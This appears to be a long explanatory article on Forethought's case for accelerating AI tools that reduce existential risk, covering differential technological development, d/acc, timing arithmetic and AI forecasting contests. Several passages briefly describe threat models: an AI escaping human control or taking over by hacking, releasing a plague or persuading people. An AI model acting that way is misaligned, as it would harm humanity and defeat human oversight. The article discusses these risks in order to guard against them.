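# AI tools for reducing existential risk, and the choice of which to build first

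## What existential security means and where the idea of protective AI came from

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The candidates that researchers discuss most include engineered pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. But AI systems can also forecast events, help opposing sides to agree, search software for flaws and look for signs of new diseases, and better versions could make a catastrophe less likely. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt made the fullest case for deliberately speeding up these uses in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle the arrival of very capable AI. They regard rapid AI progress as the greatest driver of existential risk today, and they want to direct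 some of that progress towards reducing the risk.

The proposal combines older ideas from two philosophers, Toby Ord's account of what lasting safety would be and Nick Bostrom's suggestion that people can influence the order in which technologies arrive.

### Low risk that stays low

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly, and called only those that are both global and terminal "existential". A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, and neither would a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. A risk can qualify even if the feared outcome later proves impossible. Before the first atomic test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk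 of its time, because people can only act on the best estimate they have.

In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord counts three outcomes as existential catastrophes: extinction, a collapse with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. He defines existential security as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low", according to *What is existential security*, an online post that collects his main passages on the topic.

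The second half of that definition is harder to meet. Suppose humanity cut existential risk to 1% per century and held it there. The chance of surviving *n* centuries would be 0.99 to the power *n*, which is about 37% for 100 centuries and less than 1% for 500. On average, catastrophe would arrive after 100 centuries, or about 5% of the time humans have already existed. Now suppose that each century's risk is a tenth smaller than the last: 1%, then 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. These risks add up to 0.01 / (1 − 0.9), or 10%, so the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is at least 90%. Ord calculates it as about 90.46%. A constant risk is also tolerable if it is small enough. The post gives the example of a one in 100 trillion chance per year for a trillion years, which totals about 1%.

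So removing one danger, however large, does not amount to existential security. Ord separates *preserving* humanity's potential, which means getting through the dangers of the next few decades, from *protecting* it, which means building safeguards that keep later risks small. He compares this to putting out the latest fire and then making sure that fire never seriously threatens again. Ord doesn't think each generation would have to work harder than the one before, because some work, such as understanding the risks better or building institutions to manage them, helps in every later century. He adds that there may be only a limited number of new dangerous technologies to discover. This last point is more a hope than a finding, and the case for lasting safety is much weaker unless at least one of the two points holds.

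### Changing the order of inventions

The idea of using one technology to counter another is very old. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds it among the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era who wanted to make aggressive war impractical. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught besieged cities how to defend themselves.

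Bostrom gave the modern version its name in 2002, although later writers often credit his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He thinks that if a technology is feasible and profitable, somebody will probably develop it, even if it is banned. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single violation could cause an existential catastrophe if the technology is tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild. People can still influence how fast technologies develop and, to some extent, in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, this means developing vaccines, sensors and diagnostics early and delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

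The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen objects to the premise about bans. He argues that public feeling can greatly change a technology's commercial potential, and he thinks bans should be among the tools available. Sandberg's historical examples partly support him. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before anyone had used them on a battlefield, and interest in such weapons has stayed low. Bans on human reproductive cloning have also held, mostly because few people want it. But American export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s, and drugs remain widely available after decades of prohibition. Sandberg concludes that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce, and that they tend to fail when the technology is cheap, portable and in demand.

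AI fits neither description neatly. Training a leading model takes enormous data centres that are hard to hide, but demand is huge, many companies and states are involved, and a finished model is a file that a thief can copy.

Bostrom's argument also depends on people being able to change the order in which technologies are developed, which requires separate evidence. Some of Sandberg's examples are thought experiments. For instance, nothing in science required vaccines to come after long ocean voyages, and if they had come first, they might have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas. This shows that the order was partly an accident, but not that anyone could have changed it deliberately. Clean energy is a better example because people did deliberately influence its development. Public concern about the climate led governments and companies to pay for solar power for decades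 before it became cheap.

Low-emission technology is also the model for *Differential technology development* (2022), in which Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned Bostrom's few paragraphs into a principle for research funders and regulators. The paper distinguishes three ways in which one technology can lower the risk from another. A safety technology modifies the risky one, as carbon capture does for a coal plant. A defensive technology limits the harm, as a vaccine does. A substitute does the same job with less danger. To apply the principle, someone must be able to foresee what a technology will do and shift its timing. The paper concludes only that both are "sometimes viable". According to the paper, the approach can help even when a harmful technology has spread widely, which matters for anyone who worries that it is too late to start with AI.

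### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, brought the idea to a much larger audience and added a political argument. He was responding to effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement whose followers want technology in general to advance faster. Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, shared much of their enthusiasm but thought the direction of technological progress mattered as well as its speed. He called his alternative *d/acc*, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

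Buterin's political argument is that people need a powerful protector when attacking is easy, and that protector may turn on them or refuse to leave, whereas they can govern themselves when defending is easy. His favourite example is Switzerland, which has kept power in the hands of its cantons partly because its mountains are hard to invade. He wants technology to provide similar protection in four areas: physical infrastructure, biology, computer security, and what he calls info-defence, which covers tools such as fact-checking for situations in which people disagree about who the attacker is.

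Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, praised Buterin's essay as a serious attempt to work out what differential development would involve. He also pointed out that Buterin said the pursuit of profit alone will not lead to the right technologies, but did not specify what changes to markets would. Safety is often a public good, so the people who pay for it get only part of the benefit.

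Buterin (2025) returns to the subject in *d/acc* and defends combining decentralisation, defence and acceleration by describing what goes wrong when one is missing. He argues that a decentralised world that ignores defence is still dangerous because attack is easy. A centrally run defensive programme fails if the central authority is the problem, and he cites the World Health Organization, which for years did not acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. Giving up acceleration means forgoing large benefits and letting anyone who secretly continues get ahead.

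He found one criticism from AI safety researchers compelling. They had told him that building defences is a fine plan if very powerful AI is fifty years away, but if it is only a few years away, somebody also has to slow the dangerous work down. Buterin admitted that his first essay had no specific strategy for this. He now suggested making people legally liable for the harm their AI systems do, starting with users. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed off every week, and the signatures would cover every machine or none, so no government could quietly exempt its own army.

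Even then he regarded both measures as stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. Buterin thinks the pause must be used to build defences against an AI that might try to take over by hacking computers, releasing a plague, or talking people into trusting it. *Beyond Defensive Technology* describes his idea as a version of Bostrom's with more weight on speeding up defence than on slowing down offence. That description fits the 2023 essay better than the 2025 one.

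AI companies now use this language too. OpenAI presents its Rosalind Biodefense as a way to "advance defensive acceleration in biology". *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* cites this example in a post that questions the whole contrast between attack and defence. The line between the two is sometimes unclear, as Buterin concedes, and many protective tools can also do harm.

### From technologies to uses of AI

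Forethought's proposal uses several technical terms. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available, usually a very large neural network trained on text, code and images. *Scaffolding* is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps. An *AI agent* is a model, often with scaffolding, that works towards a goal over many steps and takes actions, such as running a program, without asking a person each time. *Alignment* means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Bostrom's 2002 paper includes an early hypothetical example of alignment failing, in which someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem and it turns the whole solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked.

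The same paper nevertheless lists superintelligence among the technologies worth having early. Bostrom reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that in the meantime superintelligence could help with everything else. He treated AI as a single technology with a single arrival date. In a podcast interview about the proposal, Vaintrob takes the opposite view, that "AI is not one big thing". Some uses may arrive months or years before others, even when the underlying models are the same, and she and Cotton-Barratt hope to change that timing.

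Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) compares Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's idea with related ones. Their idea is narrower than d/acc because it deals only with AI and concentrates on existential risk, whereas Buterin wants to defend society in general. It also leaves out the half of Bostrom's definition that concerns slowing development. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think slowing down risky AI belongs in the overall effort, but they expect more from speeding up protective uses, which a single team can often do without anyone else's agreement.

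They also leave aside how developers build AI in the first place. One could instead try to help safer designs succeed, for example by favouring agents made from a language model plus scaffolding, whose steps people can read, over agents trained end to end. Forethought calls this *differential paradigm development*. It sees a strong argument for the approach, since later systems build on earlier ones and a good choice now could last. But developers of a rival design would have to compete with very rich companies, and advancing that design might speed up AI as a whole more than a single application would. The boundary between applications and the underlying designs is also blurry, since one generation's application sometimes becomes the next generation's foundation.

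Leaving design aside creates a disagreement with Buterin, who would like people to build AI as tools for now and hold off on highly autonomous agents. Several of the applications Forethought wants soonest, especially automated safety research, look very much like agents.

### Three groups of tools

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt sort the promising applications into three groups.

*Epistemic tools* help people see what is true or what will happen. Vaintrob's example is a system that grades pundits' past statements and publishes their track records.

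*Coordination tools* help parties reach, check or enforce agreements. In a negotiation with many sides, each new proposal takes so much time that the parties may only consider a few. Vaintrob imagines giving every party an AI delegate with instructions about the party's preferences and what it is willing to reveal. The delegates could work through a huge number of possible deals and present the best ones for people to accept or refuse.

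*Risk-targeted tools* each address one particular danger. Buterin noted in 2023 that a customer could design a DNA sequence and have a laboratory make and deliver it within five days. An AI system could screen these orders for sequences that could be used to make a pandemic virus. Vaintrob calls this group "sort of a cop-out" because it includes anything that helps with a specific risk.

The grouping reflects the three steps needed to survive a new danger. People have to notice it and work out what might help, agree on a plan, and carry the plan out. A failure at any step can undo the others. Vaintrob points out that many schools kept their windows closed during Covid because people were not treating ventilation as important, so the failure began at the first step. Forethought does not claim the list is complete. An AI system that raised crop yields might prevent a famine, and through it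 a war, but the two researchers guess that the most valuable applications will act directly on one of the three steps.

The groups also differ on Ord's distinction between preserving and protecting. A DNA screening system does nothing about nuclear war, and it may need replacing when the technology changes. A good forecasting system could warn of dangers that nobody has thought of yet, which makes it a better candidate for lasting safety, provided people in power consult it. Vaintrob says she often worries that somebody could build a tool like this that works, and the people who need it might never use it.

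## The argument for speeding up chosen applications

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt rest their proposal on four claims. Some AI applications would lower existential risk. People can influence when those applications arrive. While AI is improving quickly, a small change in timing can matter a lot. And one team can often speed up a useful application on its own, whereas slowing down a harmful one usually takes other people's agreement. If these claims are right, people who want to reduce existential risk should be building such applications now, or doing the preparatory work.

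Few people would deny the first claim in a weak form, since earlier warning of a pandemic or a better way to check compliance with a treaty would obviously help. The argument needs a stronger form, in which a tool lowers risk even after counting the harm people could do with it. Qureshi (2025), in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, bases this stronger claim on the rule of thumb that helping people understand the world and work together usually turns out well, provided most of them mean well. Qureshi draws heavily on Forethought's article and thanks Vaintrob for her input, so the profile is more a restatement of the case than independent confirmation of it.

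### How far the timing can move

The gain from such a project is its *counterfactual speed-up*, meaning how much earlier a tool arrives than it would have without the project. Forethought finds it hard to imagine bringing a key application forward by decades. The gain might be a few weeks or months if an application has an obvious market or is already in fashion. It might be many months or even years if few customers would pay for the application, if it is hard to picture in advance, or if something other than AI is holding it up.

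The evidence that chosen applications could be sped up is mostly the delay between a model being able to do a task and somebody offering a usable tool for it. Vaintrob thinks this delay is often months long. She also argued, in early 2025, that AI was still a small industry compared with the opportunities open to it. She recalled that 80% or 90% of the latest companies at Y Combinator, a programme for startups, were working on AI, and that people who ran such programmes were still urging more founders to begin. Her argument about the industry's size has dated quickly, but the one about delay has held up better, because designing, testing and selling a tool takes time however good the underlying model is.

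Qureshi offers Covid vaccines as a precedent. Scientists had proved the underlying mRNA technology by the mid-2000s, but the vaccines did not arrive until late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. Nobody could have made a Covid vaccine before Covid existed, which weakens the example, but it still shows that a working technology can take a long time to become a product.

### What a few months can buy

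Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous capability will arrive in month 24 and the protection against it in month 27, leaving the world exposed for three months. Speeding up the protection by four months would prevent that exposure, because the protection would arrive in month 23, one month before the danger.

The same effort could also bring the danger forward, for example if the team publishes a technique that developers of riskier systems find useful. The protection would still arrive in month 23, but the result would depend on how much sooner the danger arrives.

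| Spillover (months) | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 23 | 0 |
| 1 | 23 | 23 | 0 |
| 2 | 22 | 23 | 1 |
| 4 | 20 | 23 | 3 |
| 5 | 19 | 23 | 4 |

Any spillover above one month reopens the gap. With two months of spillover, the world is exposed for one month instead of three. With four, the exposure is as long as if the team had done nothing, and everyone has also lost four months to prepare in other ways. In general, if the protection would have come *g* months after the danger, and the effort speeds up the protection by *a* months and the danger by *s* months, the exposure is *g* − *a* + *s* months, or zero if that number is negative. The effort shortens the exposure whenever *s* is smaller than *a*, but it closes the gap only if *a* − *s* is at least *g*.

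Forethought puts some weight on reversing the order in which two capabilities arrive. How much the order matters depends on how the danger causes harm. Suppose each month of exposure carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, which is another invented number. A four-month speed-up that closes the three-month gap then removes a risk of about 3%. If the protection had been a year late, the same speed-up would have cut the risk from about 11.4% to 7.7%, a slightly larger reduction, even though the danger would still have come first. The order is decisive when a single day of exposure could be enough for catastrophe, as it might be with an AI system that tries to escape human control as soon as it can. For dangers that build up slowly, every month counts about the same, and a project can be worthwhile even if the protection still arrives after the danger. Forethought adds in a footnote that a tool also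 needs to arrive early enough for people to build other systems on top of it.

The dates in the example have to be when officials start using the tool. If engineers finish it in month 23 and officials take six months to adopt it, it protects nobody until month 29.

A month's lead also matters more when AI improves faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time the task takes a person. It originally estimated that this length doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a revision in early 2026 put the trend since 2024 at roughly ten times a year. At that rate, a four-month lead means a model can complete tasks more than twice as long, compared with about one and a half times as long at the old rate.

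Progress can also come in jumps. *Over eight months of progress in two* compares two models that Anthropic announced in February and April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The score on a combined index of AI capability rose from about 153 to about 161 in two months, a gain that had previously taken about six. These scores are rough readings from a graph, and the larger figure in the title comes from multiplying two months by an estimated 4.28-fold acceleration. Even the smaller figure makes it hard to plan around dates, because a jump of that size could bring a danger forward by as much time as people had worked to gain by speeding up a chosen application.

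Faster progress helps some kinds of protection more than others. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that as AI systems take over more of the work of AI research, offensive capabilities could arrive before the defences against them, and AI progress could speed up while human and institutional processes do not. It adds that rapid progress might instead shock governments into acting. If it does not, software defences may keep pace while laws, training and procurement fall behind. Tools that depend on those would then come into use late, even if their code was ready early.

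### Acting without permission

Like Bostrom, Forethought expects that if some developers hold back from a profitable technology, others will step in. It concludes that slowing a technology is hard to do locally, while anyone with the skills can start speeding one up. Slowing a technology also creates opponents, because many people want it for good reasons and lose out if it comes late. Vaintrob gives the example of losing medical research because of worries about engineered viruses. She prefers speeding up a defence if it would give the same protection as slowing the technology.

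The contrast is less sharp than this suggests. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* counts a wide range of actions as slowing, including some that need no treaty. Researchers might agree among themselves that certain systems are too dangerous to develop without strong grounds for thinking them safe. Public concern about very large models might move people and money to other projects. These changes would still require many people to change their minds, though not unanimous agreement.

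Acting alone also carries a risk, which Vaintrob herself raises, called the *unilateralist's curse*. Suppose ten well-meaning teams could each build a tool whose overall effect is uncertain, and nine decide that it would do more harm than good. The tenth can still build it because it doesn't need the others' agreement, and that team is probably the one that has misjudged the tool most badly.

### Four ways to speed up a tool

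Vaintrob describes a pipeline in which a model has some underlying ability, developers turn it into a system that does a particular task well, someone makes that system into a product, and people start to use it. She and Cotton-Barratt look for ways to intervene along this pipeline, but they set aside the learning algorithms at its start and, in most cases, the design of the networks, because improvements there help nearly every application at once.

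To train a model to do a task well, developers need examples of good work or a way to score attempts. Forecasting is difficult to score because asking a model to "predict" events covered in its training data tests its memory. Vaintrob suggests collecting records with reliable dates, perhaps of obscure events such as developments in a small city that no other source tracks, so that developers can check forecasts against outcomes that weren't in the model's training data. Forethought suggests collecting known errors for a tool that helps leaders avoid mistakes. To automate a field of research, it suggests collecting the working notes and conversations that researchers usually keep private.

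A way to score results can matter even more than examples. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, improved by playing against itself, and this worked because the rules determine who has won. Nobody has an equally clear rule for who has negotiated well, so a good test of negotiating tools would give developers both a target and a training signal. Forethought adds that training a system to do well on a test can also improve its other abilities, and that the best tests for speeding up a chosen application are those that do this least.

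One sympathetic reader doubted that collecting data needs many people. Storage is cheap and most organisations never delete their old drafts, so researchers could hand them over once someone is ready to train on them. One author replied that this covers only one sort of data. The records of international negotiators and the thinking of careful people in other fields would also be valuable, and organisations that work on existential risk have neither on file. Other abilities may depend on finding some equivalent of AlphaGo's self-play, which is a research problem.

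Developers can train an existing model further on a narrow set of examples or build better scaffolding around it. A forecasting team might do both, training a model on past forecasts and writing a program that gathers the relevant news before each question. Vaintrob cites a late-2023 paper from Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI. By her summary, the paper found that such additions could match the effect of using 5 to 30 times as much computing power in a model's original training. That result concerns the models of the time, so specialists may be able to add a different amount to current models, and the amount probably varies by task.

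**Computing power.** Once AI systems do much of the research at a company, its leaders can redirect that research by moving computing power between projects. If thousands of agents are running experiments to make the company's next model more capable, its leaders could assign some of them to experiments on alignment, or to better defences for the company's own networks. Computing power also matters when people use a finished tool, because many systems give better answers if they can work on a question for longer. Outsiders need to persuade companies and governments in advance to give certain applications high priority.

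The same reader objected that this is just the familiar work of getting powerful people to care about safety. The reply was that leaders must not only care but also know in advance how large a role automated research may play and when to commit a lot of computing power to it. That distinction is fair, but it weakens the claim about acting alone, because a small team that can build a dataset without asking anyone still cannot reassign a large company's computers.

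An AI tool can work well and still go unused because of barriers outside the AI itself. A civil servant may be unable to put confidential documents into a commercial chatbot, so a version with stronger privacy protection would do more good than a more capable model. Other users may need a simpler interface or a brand they trust. Funders can also create demand directly. Vaintrob mentions promising to pay the makers of a fact-checking tool a set amount if they get enough people to use it. A prototype, a prize or a conference can also persuade others that an idea is worth their time. Forethought has since published a series of "design sketches" of possible near-term tools for reasoning and coordination, in the hope that people will build them.

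Institutions change slowly, and Vaintrob names changing them as one of the things people are most likely to regret leaving late. The sceptical reader, who thought outside contractors could do most of the interface work, may well be right about screens and buttons, but a contractor cannot make a ministry trust a tool or rewrite the ministry's rules on handling secrets.

The best way to speed up an application depends on what is holding it back and how soon people need it. Indirect methods are sometimes better. For example, Forethought suggests that where a lack of good data is the obstacle, a prize for better benchmarks might achieve more than collecting the data directly.

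### Would the tools arrive anyway?

An investor who cares about existential risk may only displace one who cares about profit, in which case the tool arrives no sooner. Forethought accepts that markets correct for such efforts, but suggests that the correction could take a year or two, which would be plenty of time in the example above. It also advises choosing applications that offer little profit. Qureshi points out that financial traders will pay for forecasts that help them trade, but there is much less money in forecasting other things or in helping people reason about ethics.

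The reader who doubted the need for data collection took this advice further, arguing that most epistemic and coordination tools will probably get built by default. Politicians want to know which policies will be popular, and companies would pay for help negotiating mergers. The reader therefore thought the neglected work was mainly automating research on AI safety and governance. One author replied that the same reasoning would apply to safety research, since whoever is winning the race to build powerful AI has an obvious interest in keeping it under control. Both arguments show only that some market exists. A tool for negotiating mergers is not ready to settle a dispute between nuclear powers, and the level of control that satisfies a company may be well below what everyone else would want. For any application, the useful question is how far the version companies would build for profit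 falls short of what is needed to reduce existential risk.

A second problem is that general progress in AI can make specialised tools obsolete. Developers of translation software spent years on methods that deep learning then replaced, and the next general model could do the same to a specialised forecasting system. Vaintrob agrees that this will often happen, but thinks a temporary advantage can still be worth having if it falls between two generations of models, at a time when the world faces serious problems. She also thinks early versions can have lasting benefits, such as data or faster research. Forethought therefore favours short-term projects. For longer ones, it prefers general investments, such as good datasets, to software made for one model.

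The reply is sound, but users must adopt the system quickly to benefit. If a specialised system performs as well as general models will four months later, its advantage lasts at most four months. Users who take three months to approve it will get at most one month of benefit. Scaffolding is therefore well suited to people who can build quickly for users who are already waiting, but poorly suited to governments.

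Later automation may also mean that today's work takes very little effort to repeat. Vaintrob compares some current projects to digging a hole by hand when an excavator is on its way, and suggests that it might be better to help build the next excavator. Forethought recommends work that AI will take longer to automate, such as work that depends on human input or on experiments limited by the speed of biological processes. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Forethought's article gave an example from computer security. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification, could help contain a dangerous AI system, but the commenter thought it would be too expensive until AI was considerably more advanced. The commenter was already building agents to do it. This approach is probably the best answer to the objection, because people can prepare now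 and leave most of the labour until it is cheap.

### Does protective work hasten the danger?

The spillover in the worked example is the most serious difficulty, because it can turn a helpful project into a harmful one. Forethought divides applications according to how close they are to the core of AI development. A negotiation tool is far from the core, and its net effect on the pace of AI is probably tiny. Its success might speed AI up by adding to excitement and attracting investment, but it might also slow AI down by drawing talented people away from more general work. Tools that automate research could have a larger effect, because progress in automating one field may help to automate others. For these, Forethought would weigh the benefit of having the tool sooner against how much better prepared the world would be if nobody pursued it and AI as a whole came later.

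Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) sets a much higher bar. Conjecture, an AI company that works on safety, addressed people who see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It said that, given this belief, speeding up public progress towards AGI is "obviously bad". Extreme circumstances might justify it, but only on much stronger evidence than people usually demand. One argument Conjecture found inadequate was that advancing capabilities matters little when others are doing it too.

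Qureshi comes close to that argument in saying that these projects add very little to the billions of dollars already going into AGI. One objection is that a team too small to affect AI may also be too small to affect the tool. For a neglected application, a good reply is that a dozen people can double the effort going into treaty verification while adding almost nothing to AI as a whole. This reply is much less convincing for agents that do safety research, because an agent that can design and run alignment experiments can probably do the same for experiments on making models more capable. In terms of the example, a project on a neglected application could easily keep its spillover below one month for every four that it gains, but nobody has shown that a project on safety research agents can.

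Forecasting falls somewhere between the safer and riskier applications. Qureshi worries that a very good forecasting system could also make AI better at planning, and that AI that excels at planning could take power away from people. Fact-checking seems safer in this respect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns more generally that AI built for defence may also speed up attack, and that the effects on the balance between the two are sometimes hard to predict.

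Some people think a certain amount of spillover is useful. The post *In favor of accelerating problems you're trying to solve* argues that speeding up AI is acceptable if it leads society to adapt in ways that outweigh the downsides. It proposes giving AI tools to "white hat" hackers, who have permission to break into systems to find their weaknesses, and letting organisations learn from the results. That could work where a defender can repair a weakness soon after hearing about it, but it would help little with a danger that allows no second attempt.

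Another reader of Forethought's article worried that if humanity comes to depend on AI tools for its safety, and those tools are unreliable in similar ways, several protections could fail together. For example, a forecasting system, a treaty monitor and a safety researcher that all run on one company's model might share a blind spot. Bringing such tools forward by a few months would also mean relying on earlier, less tested models.

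### How many people should do this?

In March 2025 Forethought proposed that around 30% of people in the existential risk field should make this work their focus immediately, and thought more than half could reasonably do so once the applications become a big deal. Its reasons were that AI will do a growing share of all important work, that few people had explored the area, and that many people can work on it in parallel, while those working on policy often compete for influence over the same few decisions. In the interview, Vaintrob called 30% "just a loose number" and guessed it meant at least five times as many people as were then involved, depending on how one defines the work.

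Others who like the idea would send fewer people. The reader who wanted to concentrate on safety research thought the right share was closer to 5%. Qureshi would like to see "perhaps a few hundred more people" and describes Forethought as more optimistic. Qureshi is more cautious mainly because the area is immature, offers few ready-made jobs and includes projects that could do harm.

The gap may be smaller in headcount than it sounds. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 full-time equivalents were working on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022, though a commenter thought the count missed dozens of organisations. Thirty per cent of 1,100 is 330, which is already "a few hundred", while 5% is 55. The comparison is rough because the existential risk field also includes people who work on pandemics and nuclear war, and Qureshi's figure leaves out tools aimed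 at particular risks.

The argument supports moving more people into this work than were doing it in early 2025, but it does not support 30% over 10% or 50%. To get a figure, one would need to know how many months of speed-up an extra person adds, how quickly that falls as others join, how much spillover comes with it, and what the same person would otherwise have achieved. Forethought estimates none of these. How demanding the 30% target is also depends on who counts. If an alignment researcher who automates her own experiments counts, the target is modest and the field might reach it without any campaign. If only people who build and promote new tools count, reaching 30% would mean moving a large part of a small field away from work with a clearer record.

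The later figure, more than half, depends on AI continuing to improve quickly and spreading through the economy. Vaintrob said she would want fewer people working on this if progress levelled off or adoption took very long. METR's revised trend is evidence that AI is still improving quickly. But the faster general models improve, the sooner they overtake specialised tools and the less is lost by waiting. Rapid progress therefore strengthens the case for preparing data, users and institutions more than the case for having half the field write software.

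## AI systems that forecast events

AI forecasters are easier to judge than most epistemic tools, because anyone can check a forecast once the date has passed. The best now do about as well as expert human forecasters on questions whose answers will be known in a few months. But existential risk mostly concerns events that have never happened or may be decades away, and there is much less evidence of how accurately AI can forecast those.

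### From a worry to a probability

An AI forecaster starts by turning a user's worry into a question with a definite answer, a step that Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) calls *operationalising* the question. For example, if an official worries that bird flu will become a pandemic, the system might ask whether the World Health Organization (WHO) will declare an international emergency over bird flu before the end of 2027. Without a precise question, nobody could score the forecast, because people could later disagree about which outbreaks count. But the precise question usually misses part of the original worry. The WHO might declare an emergency late, or over an outbreak that soon fades. Forethought wants the system to try several versions of the question and explain how the answers could differ from what the user meant.

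Next the system looks for a *base rate*, meaning how often similar events have happened before. If the WHO had declared an emergency over a flu virus once in twenty years (an invented figure, like the others in this example), the base rate would be about 5% a year. The base rate depends heavily on which events are counted. Counting emergencies over any disease would give a higher number, and counting flu pandemics over several centuries would give a different one.

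The system then searches for news that makes this case different from the average, such as infections in people who have not been near animals. AI has a large advantage here. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) says a language model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. He works with Preseen, a company whose AI forecaster read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters to predict the Pope's travel plans.

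A model's answer varies from one attempt to the next, so developers usually ask several times, or ask several models, and combine the results. Metaculus, a website where people and AI systems forecast public events, runs simple bots that search the internet and then make five forecasts each. Each bot prompts its model to consider how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how the event could happen or fail to happen. Suppose five forecasts for the bird flu question were 4%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 30%. Their average is 11.2%, but their median, or middle value, is 7%. The median keeps one extreme answer from dominating, but it also discards useful information if the 30% came from the only attempt that found an important report.

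The last step is to correct consistent errors in the system's probabilities. A forecaster is well *calibrated* if the events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. If those events have happened 15% of the time, the developer can raise its 10% forecasts to 15%. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, the winning bots use several sources of research, combine forecasts, calibrate them afterwards and cap their probabilities to avoid very extreme answers.

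The way Metaculus scores forecasts explains the cap. To compare forecasters A and B, it takes the probability that each gave to what actually happened and calculates

score of A against B = 100 × ln(probability from A / probability from B).

In one example, an AI system gives an event a 60% chance and a person gives it 50%. If the event happens, the AI scores 100 × ln(0.60/0.50), or about +18.2. If it doesn't, the AI scores 100 × ln(0.40/0.50), or about −22.3, because the forecasts imply 40% and 50% chances of that outcome. On average, the AI gains about two points if the true chance is 60% and loses about two if it is 50%, so an honest estimate gives the best expected score. Extreme mistakes lose many more points. For example, a forecaster who gives 1% to something that happens, when a rival gave it 10%, loses about 230 points, enough to cancel a dozen gains of 18 points.

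A system that never forecasts below 1% would give a one-in-a-hundred danger and a one-in-ten-thousand danger the same probability. That limit is sensible in a tournament, but anyone deciding which existential risks to work on needs to distinguish the two.

### How AI compares with people

Metaculus regularly sets a team of AI bots against a team of ten "Pros", human forecasters chosen for their excellent records. In *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, Wilson (2026) analysed the spring 2026 contest, in which 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions about politics, economics, sport and other topics. The Pros answered 99 of these questions, which Metaculus had drawn largely at random. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, whereas the bots had an hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots for the team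 by their results on the questions the Pros had not answered, so that a bot could not be selected for being lucky on the questions that decided the contest.

The latest results, reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), put the Pros 0.26 points per question ahead of the ten best bots. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time, so the lead is very weak evidence that the Pros are better. It also doesn't prove that the teams are equal. The spring result was almost as close, yet it was still compatible with a true lead for the Pros of nearly five points.

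| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros (points per question) |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point gap is like the Pros giving the actual outcome a 61% chance when the bots gave it 50%, and a 0.26-point gap is like 50.1% against 50%.

Only a few well-built systems have caught up, though. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, about as badly as the best ten had in 2024. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. De Neufville says top human forecasters already use AI to find information, so the contest is no longer purely between people and machines.

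People and AI systems also compete individually in the Metaculus Cup. An AI won it for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In the spring Cup, two people finished ahead of the best AI. Each Cup has only about fifty questions, and *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, says luck plays a heavy part in every such competition. The September win is good evidence that AI is among the top forecasters, but weaker evidence that it is the best.

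ForecastBench, another test, compares AI with "superforecasters", the unusually accurate forecasters described in a 2015 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Tetlock is president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI and 62.8 for ordinary people. Perfect foresight would score 100, and answering 50% to every question would score 50. A forecaster could score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that did not.

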